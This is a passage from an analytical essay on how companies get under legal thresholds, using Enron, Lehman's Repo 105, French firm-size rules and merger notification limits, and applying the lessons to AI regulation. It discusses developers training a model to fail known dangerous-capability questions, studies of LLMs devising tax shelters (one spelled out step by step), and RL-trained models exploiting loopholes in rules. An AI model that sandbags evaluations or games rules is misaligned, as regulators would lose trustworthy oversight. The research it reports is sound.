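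Open wording also has a drawback in accounting that the tax scholars mention less. After the scandals of the early 2000s, Congress told the SEC, the American securities regulator, to study how accounting standards should be written. Its staff found that detailed rules often gave companies a way around a standard's intention. But they found that standards consisting only of principles could be hard to enforce, because they gave companies and auditors so little guidance on using their judgement.

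### Keeping the scoring secret

Students who know which topics will be on an exam study only those, while students who don't know are safest studying the whole syllabus. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model this idea formally and work out when the benefits of secrecy outweigh its drawbacks. They cite American law schools, which knew exactly how a magazine ranked them. Some cut full-time enrollment to raise their median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

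In the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks without neglecting either. One task is easier for the worker, but only the worker knows which. Let *a* be the effort spent on the easier task and *b* the effort spent on the harder one. The cost to the worker is ½(*a* + λ*b*)², where λ > 1 measures how much harder the harder task is. The employer can't see effort and pays according to a slightly inaccurate measure of performance on each task.

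A worker who knows that both tasks pay equally will put all their effort into the easier one. The employer could correct this by paying λ times as much for the harder task, but doesn't know which task that is. Letting the worker choose between pay schemes doesn't help, because a scheme that pays extra for one task is most attractive to the worker who finds that task easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that when pay rises in proportion to measured performance and the worker knows the rates, no set of schemes can get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks.

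So the employer tosses a coin. In the simplest version, heads means that pay depends only on one task and tails means that it depends only on the other, and the worker has to choose how to spend the effort before the toss. Somebody who works only on the easier task will earn either a lot or nothing extra. A worker who dislikes risk will therefore put some effort into the other task as insurance. If β is the rate of pay and *r* measures the worker's dislike of risk, the worker's choice satisfies two equations:

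*a* + λ*b* = β/(1 + λ)

*a* − *b* = ln(λ)/(*r*β)

The first equation gives the total effort, weighted by difficulty. The second gives the imbalance between the tasks, which shrinks as the worker becomes more averse to risk or as the stakes rise.

Suppose the harder task takes 20 per cent more effort (λ = 1.2), with β = 1 and *r* = 4. With all results multiplied by 100, the worker puts about 23 into the easier task and 19 into the harder one. A known scheme that paid equally for both tasks and produced the same total would get 45 on the easier task and 0 on the harder one. If the employer gives the neglected task three times the weight of the other, the coin toss raises the value of the work from about 11 to 20. A worker a quarter as averse to risk (*r* = 1) would split the effort less evenly, with 31 on the easier task and 12 on the harder one.

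The employer has to pay the worker extra for taking the risk, and sometimes the extra pay costs more than the better balance is worth. Ederer and colleagues show that a known scheme is always better if the employer knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker hardly minds risk, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. Secrecy works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk, and the employer can measure performance accurately.

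This supports Levmore's double blind rule more directly than it supports vague standards. Both pay formulas are precise, and the worker knows them and the odds, but not which one will count. Ederer and colleagues also considered an employer who chooses the formula after seeing the results, which is closer to a court applying a standard. That employer tends to reward whichever task the worker neglected, so the worker has even more reason to balance the two. A real court might be less predictable, and the model has no lawyers who can argue about what the formula means.

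### Secrecy and numbers in AI

Weisbach's multiplication is less of a worry in AI than in tax, because there are few leading AI developers, while hundreds of clients may buy a tax scheme. But each use may do far more harm in AI. In the mixing bowl example, 400 uses cost $20,000,000, and a single AI model exempted from safeguards on a technicality could do more damage than that. Legislators who write AI thresholds therefore have reason to consider rare workarounds, even if only one developer would ever try them.

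Regulators could also set an unseen exam, publishing the dangerous abilities they care about and the score that triggers stronger safeguards, but drawing the questions at random from a large secret collection. A developer could then no longer get under the threshold by training its AI to fail a few known questions. The theoretical model's conditions partly hold here, because developers know more than regulators about which tests are easy to manipulate, and a regulator that worries about several kinds of attack doesn't want any of them neglected. It is less clear whether large companies dislike risk enough, although the equations suggest that higher stakes can make up for a greater willingness to gamble.

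None of this works if the developer writes the test, because a developer that sets its own thresholds, chooses the questions and marks the answers knows the full scoring scheme. Only an outside tester can keep the scheme secret from the developer.

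## How do lawyers, accountants and bankers build a compliant arrangement?

Few taxpayers could design a scheme like the mixing bowl themselves, so they hire people who can. McBarnet interviewed lawyers, accountants and regulators about this work in Britain and Australia, and she studied creative accounting with Christopher Whelan. She describes professionals searching the law for gaps, for exemptions, and for rigid definitions that show them what to avoid. A gap lets an adviser ask where the law forbids what a client wants to do. An exemption is a category that the adviser can rearrange the client's affairs to fit.

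One of her examples involves a British proposal to charge value added tax (VAT) on household fuel. Some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company, although the boilers stayed in the basement. The company bought the fuel and, as a business, could reclaim the VAT it paid. It then sold the residence hot water, which carried no VAT. At a tax rate of 10 per cent, a residence whose fuel cost £100,000 would save £10,000, and the government would collect nothing.

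As in the mixing bowl, each step is ordinary on its own, and the adviser's contribution was to combine them.

### Control without ownership

McBarnet and Whelan's favourite example is the "orphan subsidiary", which British companies used in the 1980s to make their accounts look healthier. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' profits, losses, assets and debts in its accounts so that investors could see everything it controlled. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board.

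Suppose A wants to borrow £80 million for a risky takeover without showing the debt. Its lawyers set up B with equal amounts of ordinary and preference shares. A takes the ordinary shares and its bank takes the preference shares, so A owns exactly half of the capital, and the legal threshold is more than half. A and the bank then appoint two directors each, so A doesn't control the composition of the board. But each of A's directors has two votes and each of the bank's has one, so A's directors win every disagreement by four votes to two.

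B now borrows the £80 million and carries out the takeover on A's instructions. If A has £100 million of debt and £100 million of shareholders' money, its accounts show a debt-to-equity ratio of 1. Including B's debt would raise the ratio to 1.8. Analysts use such ratios to value shares, and lenders use them to limit further borrowing, so A can gain a good deal from the lower figure. Its managers may also gain if their pay depends on the group's results.

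The lawmakers had used ownership and board appointments as signs of control because the three usually go together, but the lawyers found a way to separate them. They could also argue that the law required directors to keep a company out of the group accounts if it fell just outside the definition. In 1981 prosecutors had won a case against directors who included in their group accounts a company they had not fully acquired, although the directors argued that they effectively controlled it and that including it gave a truer picture. After the case, the Department of Trade stressed that companies must follow the specific definitions strictly. Advisers could then cite both the case and the statement in support. Parliament broadened the definition in 1989.

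### Enron and the 3 per cent rule

American accounting rules created a similar opportunity through a numerical threshold. The rules applied to special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for a particular deal. A company could treat such an entity as independent if an outside owner controlled it, invested at least 3 per cent of the value of its assets and kept that money at risk. An entity with $100 million of assets could therefore borrow $97 million, and the company behind it could leave the debt off its own balance sheet.

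Enron, an American energy company, relied on this rule until shortly before its bankruptcy in late 2001. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) presents what a committee of Enron's own directors found out about these entities. The committee could not compel anyone to testify, and several of the people most involved refused to answer most or all of its questions.

Enron and a Californian public pension fund jointly controlled a $500 million investment partnership, so its debts did not appear on Enron's balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted the fund to move its money to a larger partnership, and it needed a new partner to buy the fund's share. An Enron employee, Michael Kopper, set up an entity called Chewco to buy it. Enron and Kopper could not find an outside investor to supply the 3 per cent, and they financed the purchase almost entirely with debt. Enron kept both Chewco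 and the partnership off its balance sheet anyway.

When Enron and its auditor, Andersen, examined Chewco closely in 2001, they concluded that it had never qualified. Another entity had failed the same test. Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997. The correction added between $561 million and $711 million to its reported debt in each year to 2000 and cut its total profit for those years by $508 million, or about 19 per cent.

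Chewco was therefore a failed attempt at compliance, and Powers and colleagues could not establish whether carelessness, bad judgement or self-interest was to blame. But if Enron had found an independent owner to put up the 3 per cent, it could have hidden the same debt within the rules. The threshold required so little outside money that knowing Chewco met it would have given investors almost no information about who bore the risk. The threshold did have the merit of leaving little room to argue that Chewco had passed once somebody checked the figures, although nobody checked them properly for four years.

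Other Enron entities supplied what looked like insurance. In a normal hedge, a company pays somebody else to bear the loss if an investment falls in value. Enron made such agreements with entities whose main asset was Enron's own shares. Suppose one holds $100 million of these shares and promises to cover Enron's losses on other investments. If the investments lose $60 million, the entity owes Enron that amount, and Enron can report that its loss is covered. But Enron supplied the shares, so in effect it is paying itself. If the shares have meanwhile lost half their value, the entity has only $50 million and can't pay in full.

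Entities of this kind, known as the Raptors, accounted for $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported in the second half of 2000. The committee called the agreements "accounting" hedges because they changed the reported figures without transferring any real risk to an outsider. When Enron's investments and its shares fell together, the Raptors ran out of money.

### Lehman's quarter-ends

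The investment bank Lehman Brothers used a different distinction, between a loan and a sale. Banks often raise cash for a few days through a repurchase agreement, or repo. The bank hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back at a slightly higher price. This works like a loan, and a bank normally records it as one, so the securities stay on its balance sheet alongside the cash and the debt.

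In a "Repo 105", Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105 per cent of the cash it received. This margin allowed Lehman to record the transaction as a sale under accounting rules, according to extracts in Institutional Investor from court-appointed examiner Anton Valukas's report on the bank's collapse. Lehman then removed the securities from its balance sheet, although it had promised to take them back within days.

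Lehman wanted this because investors had begun to worry in 2007 about banks' leverage, the ratio of their assets to their shareholders' capital. A bank with $27 billion of capital and $450 billion of assets that count towards the ratio has a ratio of 16.7. If it raises $50 billion with an ordinary repo, its assets rise to $500 billion and the ratio to 18.5. Using the cash to pay off other debts brings the ratio back to 16.7. With a Repo 105, the cash replaces the securities, so assets stay at $450 billion. Paying off other debts then reduces them to $400 billion and the ratio to 14.8. A few days into the next quarter, the bank borrows again to buy the securities back, and the ratio returns to 16.7.

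Lehman did this on a growing scale at the end of three successive quarters, when it had to publish its figures.

| Quarter ending | Repo 105 total | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's actual leverage was falling, but it was well above the published figure each time. In its working papers, Lehman's auditor treated a change of 0.1 in the ratio as usually large enough to matter, and Repo 105 lowered the published ratio by at least 1.7.

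A Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo with the same securities and largely the same trading partners, so it made little sense as a way of raising cash. To make the transactions look like regular business, Lehman's internal rules required staff to keep the total during the month at about 80 per cent or more of the month-end amount, and the month-end amount below 120 per cent of the daily average. Lehman broke these rules. A former financial controller said they ensured a legitimate business purpose, but the examiner could see no reason for them except to make the transactions less conspicuous.

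### What a professional opinion buys

To record a sale, Lehman needed a lawyer's opinion that the transfer was legally a sale, but it found no American law firm willing to give one. The ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says* explains that Lehman relied instead on an opinion that Linklaters, a London firm, had given for its European operations. When Lehman's American companies wanted to use Repo 105, they moved their securities to its London company, which carried out the transaction for them. The article adds that there was no suggestion that Linklaters had broken British law.

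That letter covered only a narrow question of English law. Lehman could not have presented its accounts as it did without the letter, but the letter did not establish that the accounts gave investors a fair picture. Professionals can each give a defensible answer to the question they are asked while the whole arrangement misleads everyone outside it. Enron's advisers were more closely involved. Andersen helped to structure the deals and then audited the accounts. It billed $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco deal and those with two related partnerships, on top of its normal audit fees.

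A legal opinion can also protect the client if the arrangement fails. McBarnet calls this function of creative compliance "fraud insurance". The documents and opinions show that the client had an argument at the time, even if it was what practitioners call a "bullish" one.

American tax law makes this protection fairly explicit. According to Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, a taxpayer who discloses a scheme may avoid penalties if it has a "reasonable basis" in the law, which is a much lower standard than being correct. Many schemes meet it even though they would lose in court, and their users hope that nobody will audit them.

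Suppose a scheme saves a company $1,000,000 in tax. The authorities examine one such scheme in five and would win three quarters of those cases, so the company has a 15 per cent chance of losing. If losing means only paying the tax, the expected cost is $150,000 and the scheme is worth $850,000 before fees. If losing also means $5,000,000 in fines and lost business, the expected cost is $900,000 and the scheme is worth only $100,000. An opinion that reliably prevented the extra losses would be worth up to $750,000, even though its argument would probably fail in court.

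A lawyer's opinion offers limited protection, because it covers only the facts that the client gave the lawyer, and the client may be hiding others. Enron sold seven assets to two related partnerships near the end of two quarters in 1999, then bought five of them back. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that in three cases Enron had promised in advance to protect the buyer from loss. If so, Enron kept the risk and was probably wrong to record a sale, however good the paperwork. They also noted that some of the repurchases might have innocent explanations.

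In Lehman's case the main problem was what the bank told investors. The examiner left open whether Repo 105 technically complied with the accounting standard. He objected that Lehman never disclosed the practice and said in its accounts that it treated repos as loans. He concluded that there was enough evidence to support legal claims against several executives and the auditor, but he did not find them liable. A company can thus apply a rule correctly and still mislead people about what it has done. Creative compliance often depends on not disclosing the arrangement, because investors would not be impressed by a lower leverage ratio if they knew it would last only a week.

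Prosecutors may pursue the lies told about an arrangement without challenging the technique used to build it. McBarnet (2006), in *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?*, argues that the government's enforcement strategy after Enron did not directly address creative compliance. Companies could conclude that they should avoid Enron's mistakes and continue creative compliance with better advice.

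### How tax lawyers see their work

McBarnet's interviews show that practitioners use legal setbacks to learn how to improve a scheme. British judges objected that one set of transactions had no business purpose and was "all over by lunch", so planners gave later schemes a business purpose, a longer timetable and what one interviewee called "careful minuting". Lehman's rules about month-end totals served much the same function.

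Practitioners also tested their ideas on the authorities. Accountants and officials told McBarnet that advisers often asked the British tax office for informal views on "hypothetical" or "no-names" transactions. The officials disliked giving such rulings, but they learned useful information from the questions about what planners were thinking.

Researchers who study how people experience the law have mostly concentrated on ordinary and poor people, so there is less evidence about elite lawyers. Cornut St-Pierre (2019), in *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers*, examined documents about a tax scheme that was designed by the Canadian office of KPMG, an accounting firm, and had recently been uncovered by Canadian journalists. Cornut St-Pierre suggests that the lawyers see law as something global, as an activity that rules make possible and as private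 know-how. This is quite different from the public's usual view that a tax scheme obeys a fixed set of rules to the letter.

Lehman's search fits this description well, since it found a legal opinion in London that it could not find in America. Cornut St-Pierre finds this hopeful, because a scheme whose legality depends on an unusual view of law is more fragile than people assume, and other lawyers may be able to argue against it. However, the documents from one scheme are better evidence of how lawyers work than of what they privately believe, and KPMG's lawyers may not be typical.

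### Using AI to search for loopholes

Designing tax schemes takes skills that few people have. Blair-Stanek and colleagues reconstructed 36 known American schemes from public sources, and each took a tax expert at least nine hours to work out and check. Many such experts charge over $1,000 an hour, and at that rate all 36 would have cost at least $324,000.

The researchers then tested whether AI models could do this work. They gave two models from 2024 the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, but none of the steps. An expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview had produced a fully working scheme in 11 of the 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7. Supplying the relevant texts spared the models much of the search.

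One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It combines a common trust fund, which pools investments and passes the gains and losses to its participants, with a straddle, which is a pair of bets where one gains what the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90 per cent of the fund, and one bet loses $1,000,000 while the other gains $1,000,000. The fund closes the losing bet first, which gives the taxpayer a $900,000 loss to set against other income. The other participants then put in enough money to raise their share from 10 to 90 per cent. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet, and the taxpayer reports only $100,000 of the gain. The fund breaks even, but the taxpayer reports a net loss of $800,000. Because both bets close in the same year, the scheme avoids Congress's restrictions on straddles.

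The researchers predicted in 2022 that AI would be able to invent such schemes from legal texts alone. In an article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *chatgpt generates a novel tax strategy* (2026), they call this one the first to be publicly disclosed.

The models were worse at recognising schemes that would fail. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues replaced a crucial step in each known scheme with one that ruined it, three newer models still rated 12 to 20 of the 36 altered schemes potentially viable. An adviser using these models would have received many bad schemes along with the good ones and needed an expert to sort them. Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026) says generative AI is now embedded in tax practice, but warns that models may cite legal authorities that do not exist.

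AI models may also find loopholes without anyone asking them to. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) simulated 32 real sets of rules without their later amendments. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, and told it only the rules and how it would be scored. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, they patched the rules and continued. It found strategies matching 61 per cent of the amendments that real institutions had made.

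In the simulation of airline tickets, one plan exploited nine of the ten loopholes on the researchers' list. Part of the plan was for the traveller to book a cheap flight with a connection in the city they want to reach, and leave the airport there. They would bring only hand luggage, because checked bags would continue to the ticket's final destination.

Even without training, the same model found 54 per cent of the historical loopholes when the researchers sampled many answers. In rule systems set in fictional worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one. Some of the historical loopholes may also have been familiar from published accounts. But when Liu and colleagues continued the training for ten times as long in five of the simulations, the model kept finding new loopholes. Some later strategies kept the old trick and changed only enough to satisfy the wording of the patches,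 much as tax planners' schemes do.

Liu and colleagues used fairly small models that anyone can download, and both studies probably understate what the best current models can do. But the simulations are simpler than real institutions, so a strategy that earns points in a simulation might still fail in practice because a bank refuses to take part or an official asks an awkward question.

AI could change which schemes are worth selling by making them cheaper to devise. Suppose a scheme costs $500,000 to devise, plus $50,000 per client for documents and a legal opinion, and saves each client $100,000. It needs ten clients to break even. If AI reduces the cost of devising it to $5,000, one client is enough. Advisers could then devise a different scheme for each client, and authorities who discovered one would learn little about the others.

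Tax authorities partly rely on advisers to tell them about new schemes. Michel's *Indicator deep dive* (2026) explains that the United States has required promoters to report certain tax shelters since 1984. Several countries now use warning signs, such as an adviser who insists on secrecy or charges a share of the tax saved. A company that finds its own scheme with AI might show neither sign. Michel also reports that mandatory reporting is declining.

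The other $50,000 might not fall as fast, because somebody still has to sign the opinion, and much of its value as fraud insurance comes from the signer's reputation. If finding schemes becomes almost free, the number in use may depend mainly on how many respectable professionals are willing to vouch for them.

Governments can use the same tools. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave their full collection of schemes to researchers at the American tax authority and published only five. Liu and colleagues suggest testing rules in simulation before they take effect. In *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026), the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro draws a parallel with Microsoft's use of automated logic to find faults in Windows device drivers before releasing them. But after finding a loophole, a government still has to change the law. *can we rely on law*, an article on the forum LessWrong, warns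 that legal repairs may be too slow if AI speeds up the search for loopholes, although it is optimistic that institutions can adapt if they prepare.

AI developers would be well equipped to search for loopholes in AI thresholds, since they can use their most capable models before anyone else. But they would have fewer rules to combine than a tax planner. The hot-water scheme depended on combining separate rules about businesses, fuel and water, and the American tax code has a vast number of rules. A short law with one threshold and few exemptions offers far fewer combinations, so a regulator has a better chance of finding the loopholes first.

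## How much activity gathers just below a stated line?

Enron and Lehman show how a determined company can exploit a threshold, but a lawmaker can't judge from two scandals how common such behaviour is. Economists estimate this by looking for bunching. If people arrange their affairs to stay under a line, unusually many will end up just below it and unusually few just above. Economists first used the method to study taxes and have since applied it in many other fields as they gained access to more government records, according to Kleven's 2016 review, *Bunching*.

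### Measuring the excess

Suppose companies must notify the government before any merger worth more than $100 million. An economist sorts several years of mergers by price and counts them.

| Price ($ million) | Mergers expected | Mergers observed |
|---|---|---|
| 85–90 | 110 | 110 |
| 90–95 | 105 | 105 |
| 95–100 | 100 | 140 |
| 100–105 | 95 | 65 |
| 105–110 | 90 | 80 |
| 110–115 | 85 | 85 |

The economist estimates the middle column by fitting a smooth curve to the mergers well away from the line. This shows roughly how many mergers there would have been near $100 million if the law had treated all prices alike. The estimate is 100 mergers between $95 million and $100 million, but there were 140, so the excess is (140 − 100)/100, or 40 per cent. There were also 40 fewer mergers than expected just above the line, which suggests that companies reduced the price of deals that would otherwise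 have been slightly over $100 million.

The percentage depends on how wide a band the economist chooses. If all 40 extra mergers cost between $99 million and $100 million, where the curve predicts about 20, the excess in that narrower band is 200 per cent. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Economists can avoid this by converting the excess into a distance. The curve predicts about 20 mergers per $1 million, so the 40 extra mergers equal the number it predicts in the first $2 million above the line.

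The estimate is accurate only if the curve is, and the curve assumes that nothing else causes bunching at the line. But thresholds are usually round numbers, which people tend to favour anyway. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, a study of income tax in Pakistan, Kleven and Waseem (2012) found that almost 60 per cent of self-employed people reported their income in exact thousands of rupees. Reported incomes showed a large spike at 250,000 rupees, where the tax rate did not change. Kleven and Waseem therefore compared the tax thresholds with similarly round numbers that had no effect on tax, and counted only the additional bunching.

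### The size of the jump and the ease of moving

In many countries, a higher tax rate applies only to income above a threshold. In Pakistan at the time, it applied to the whole income, so earning one more rupee could cost somebody thousands. Economists call such a jump in tax a notch, or a kink if only the rate on additional income changes.

Suppose people pay tax on their whole income at 5 per cent if they earn up to 300,000 rupees and at 7.5 per cent if they earn more. Somebody who earns 300,000 keeps 285,000. Somebody who earns 305,000 keeps only about 282,000, and would have to earn more than 308,108 to keep more than 285,000. Nobody who understood the system and could freely adjust their income would choose to earn between 300,000 and 308,108.

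Kleven and Waseem studied every personal income tax return filed over three years, about a million a year. Self-employed people bunched sharply below the thresholds where the tax rate jumped, and more so where the jump was larger. The bunching was stronger at 300,000 rupees, where the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, than at 200,000, where it rose by one.

In 2008 the government moved the thresholds for wage earners and let them choose an alternative system in which tax rose steeply above each threshold but did not jump. The bunching at the old thresholds disappeared, except for a little at 500,000 rupees. Many wage earners below that income did not have to file a tax return, so a few people may have kept their income below it to avoid the paperwork. The new thresholds produced little or no bunching, even though the tax on each additional rupee just above them ranged from 20 to 60 per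 cent. This is good evidence that the jumps had caused the earlier bunching.

Even with a jump, many people did not move. Between 50 and 80 per cent of the self-employed people whom the curve placed in the range where earning less would leave them better off were still there. Among wage earners, who have less control over their income, the figure was about 90 per cent. The excess of wage earners below the thresholds was only 50 to 80 per cent of the expected density. Because only about one in ten wage earners moved, Kleven and Waseem estimate that bunching among them would be ten times larger if everyone could respond. Among the self-employed, it would be two to five times larger.

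Mistakes were one obstacle. People who had filed tax returns before were less likely to report an income in the range that left them worse off. Another Pakistani rule taxed people at the lower rates for wage earners if self-employment provided less than half of their income. A surprising number reported exactly half, so they were taxed at the higher rates. They may have divided their income into two equal parts, or they may have aimed for the line without realising that exactly half was too much.

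A large company with good lawyers is less likely to make this mistake, so it could probably respond to a threshold better than ordinary taxpayers do.

### Real changes and false reports

Bunching can result from changes in what people do or only in what they report. This difference is central to a dispute about French employment law, which requires firms with 50 or more employees to set up a works council to represent their staff, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other things.

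*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records covering about 200,000 manufacturing firms a year. In these records, many firms have 49 employees and far fewer have 50. Firms also tended to stay at 49. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees still had 49 the next year, while only 4 per cent of firms with 47 stayed at 47.

Garicano and colleagues estimated from the distribution of firm sizes that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4 per cent of France's national output, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. In their model, much of the loss comes from productive firms that employ too few people, either to stay below the line or because labour costs more above it.

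But the researchers had taken their employee counts from the firms' own tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recounted the employees using payroll records, which firms submit for social security. Firms face heavy fines for errors in these records. The new count used the same definition of the workforce as the tax return, and the spike at 49 disappeared.

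The researchers compared the two figures for each firm. The share of firms declaring fewer employees than they had on the payroll rose from about 50 per cent to 70 per cent around the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to understate the number by one, firms with 51 by two, and so on, which careless counting would not produce.

Firms could understate their workforce on the tax return without changing their tax bill or incurring a penalty, and doing so could help them avoid having to set up a works council. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) explains that the legal number of employees depended on details of contracts and working hours that neither workers nor outside unions could obtain. The declared number was often available online, so a union deciding whether a firm needed a works council might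 have no other information. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent when the declared workforce passed 49, but hardly changed when the real workforce reached 50.

Garicano and colleagues thought false reporting was unlikely to explain their results. They argued that workers are harder to hide than revenue, and noted that France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Firms also had no reason to lie about investment or hours, and the researchers found that those near the threshold had more of both per worker, as one would expect if they were avoiding new hires.

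That last argument is weaker than it looks. If a firm with 52 workers declares 49, its calculated investment per worker will be 6 per cent too high, even if it reports the investment honestly. Inspectors also do little to deter a false number on a form they have no reason to check.

The payroll data do not completely refute the cost estimate. Garicano and colleagues reported similar results with payroll data, because their estimate depends mainly on how many fewer firms of every size there are above the threshold, and much less on the spike at 49. But they assumed that firms above the threshold carried out the duties, and many did not. Askenazy and colleagues also found that firms that under-reported their workforce grew about as much afterwards as comparable firms that did not. The real cost of the threshold may therefore be much smaller than 3.4 per cent of national output.

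In other cases, most of the response is real. Pakistani employers report wages directly to the tax authority, so employees can't easily lie about them. Kleven and Waseem found that bunching in these wages was about two thirds as large as bunching in taxable income, which also reflects other earnings and deductions. They concluded that about two thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in work or pay.

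Researchers can also use bunching to estimate how much people hide. Pakistan taxed companies on either their profits or their turnover, whichever produced the larger bill. Exaggerating costs reduces a tax on profits but not a tax on turnover, so a company's incentive to exaggerate changes where it switches from one tax to the other. Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2015) studied the bunching at that point in *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* and estimated that turnover taxes reduced evasion by up to 60 to 70 per cent of corporate income.

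The French and Pakistani results both suggest that lawmakers should consider who supplies the number as well as where to set the threshold. In AI, a developer's records of training computation are more like a payroll, while a score from its own test of dangerous abilities is more like the employee count on a French tax return.

### When bunching defeats the purpose

Bunching is sometimes harmless, or even what lawmakers hoped for. If a pollution limit leads many factories to cut their emissions to just below it, the factories bunched there are complying. A French firm that really stops at 49 employees may reduce economic growth somewhat, but it is still one of the small firms that lawmakers meant to exempt. But a firm that employs 52 people and declares 49 deprives its workers of a council to which they are legally entitled.

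Mergers are more worrying. The United States requires companies to notify the competition authorities before most mergers above a certain value, so that officials can review them and stop those that would harm consumers. If that value were $100 million, the only two hospitals in a town could avoid review by lowering the price of their merger from $101 million to $99 million, though it would be just as harmful.

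Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 per cent more deals than expected just below the thresholds. They describe some of their checks in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), a summary of their work on American deals from 2001 to 2019. The authorities change the threshold each year, and the bunching moved with it, so a preference for round prices can't explain it. The researchers found no bunching below the following year's threshold, which did not yet apply, or among hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt.

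Companies may have used contract terms to keep the value down. Deals just below the threshold were more likely to include an earnout, a promise to pay the seller more later if the business does well. Suppose a buyer pays $92 million now and promises another $20 million if sales reach a target. If the companies put the chance of success at 65 per cent, the promise is worth $13 million and the whole deal $105 million. If they put it at 35 per cent, the promise is worth $7 million and the deal $99 million. An outsider would find it hard to prove which estimate was honest.

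Sellers accepted lower prices partly because they got other things in return. Buyers were more likely to keep the target's chief executive, pay entirely in cash, extend insurance for the target's directors and agree not to claim compensation for small breaches of the contract.

Other evidence suggests that some of these deals harmed competition and were not just a way to avoid paperwork. Deals between companies in the same industry were more likely to fall just below the threshold, especially if the companies were in the same state and had few competitors. When such a deal became public, rivals' share prices rose, which makes sense if the merger would let the whole industry charge more, since rivals gain nothing when a buyer only avoids paperwork. In retail, the researchers also found that rivals raised their prices after these mergers.

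Most of the 40 extra mergers in the earlier table might have passed a review. *Stealth mergers and investment outcomes* reports that in the 2020 financial year, the authorities investigated about 8.4 per cent of the reported mergers that were no more than $50 million above the threshold. At that rate, they would have investigated only three or four of the 40. But companies have most reason to avoid a review if they expect trouble, so the actual number might be higher.

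Much of the harm from a threshold may occur without any bunching just below it. In 2001, Congress sharply raised the threshold for reporting mergers, which had been between $10 million and $15 million, and the number of notifications fell by 70 per cent. Wollmann explains in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that mergers between direct competitors then became more common among the deals that no longer had to be reported. A company buying a competitor for $30 million did not need to adjust the price to avoid reporting the deal, because the new threshold was well above that amount.

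Studies of bunching also miss deals with no public price, which made up almost 60 per cent of Wollmann's sample of more than 123,000 mergers. Wollmann could work out some of these prices from the buyer's accounts. For example, if a company spent $60 million on two acquisitions in a year and announced that one cost $25 million, the other must have cost $35 million. Most of the prices found this way were between about $10 million and $100 million, so most of these deals would have required notification under the old law but not under the new one. Exempt mergers between competitors affected $273 billion of output if only deals with public prices are counted, and $658 billion if the others are included.

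A threshold can also measure the wrong thing. Another test in the merger law uses the value of a company's assets in its accounts, but accounting rules leave out most intangible assets. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024) found in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* that thousands of acquisitions went unreported as a result. A lack of bunching is therefore weak evidence that a threshold works, because the companies it was meant to catch may already be below it.

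### When there are only a few firms

All this work depends on having many cases near the line. In the earlier table, the curve predicts 100 mergers just below the line, and chance would produce 140 or more only about once in 10,000 times. If the curve predicted five mergers and there were seven, the excess would still be 40 per cent, but chance would produce seven or more almost one time in four. Even with about a million tax returns a year, Kleven and Waseem left out the highest thresholds for wage earners because too few people earned that much.

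The handful of leading AI developers each complete only a few very large training runs a year. A count of runs just below a compute threshold, or of chips just below an export limit, is therefore unlikely to be convincing on its own. Researchers would also have too few cases to reliably estimate what companies would have done without the threshold.

Investigators can still learn a lot from one company. The reason Lehman paid extra for Repo 105 at the end of each quarter was clear without data on thousands of banks. A regulator could look for similar signs in an AI developer's plans and internal messages, and in how the developer responds when a threshold changes. If a company had planned one design for years and altered it shortly after the government announced a new limit, the timing would be some evidence that the limit prompted the change.

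Lawmakers can also give people less reason to stay below a threshold. The Pakistani reform suggests that people bunch much less below the line if the burden above it grows gradually than if it all applies at once. An AI law could similarly require a little more testing at each of several levels, although each level would be another line to check and argue about.

A 2019 French law was meant to soften the effect of the country's employment thresholds (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025, *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif*). Some duties, including profit-sharing, now apply only after a firm has been above the threshold for five years in a row. That delay is sensible for a firm that hires extra staff for a busy season, but an AI developer given five years could release and retire several generations of models before those duties applied.

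## Do people comply better when the wording is open?

If a precise threshold encourages people to stay just below it, lawmakers could replace the number with a description of what they want. Accounting offers good evidence on how people respond, because American and international standards long covered the same leases but were worded differently.

### The 89 per cent lease

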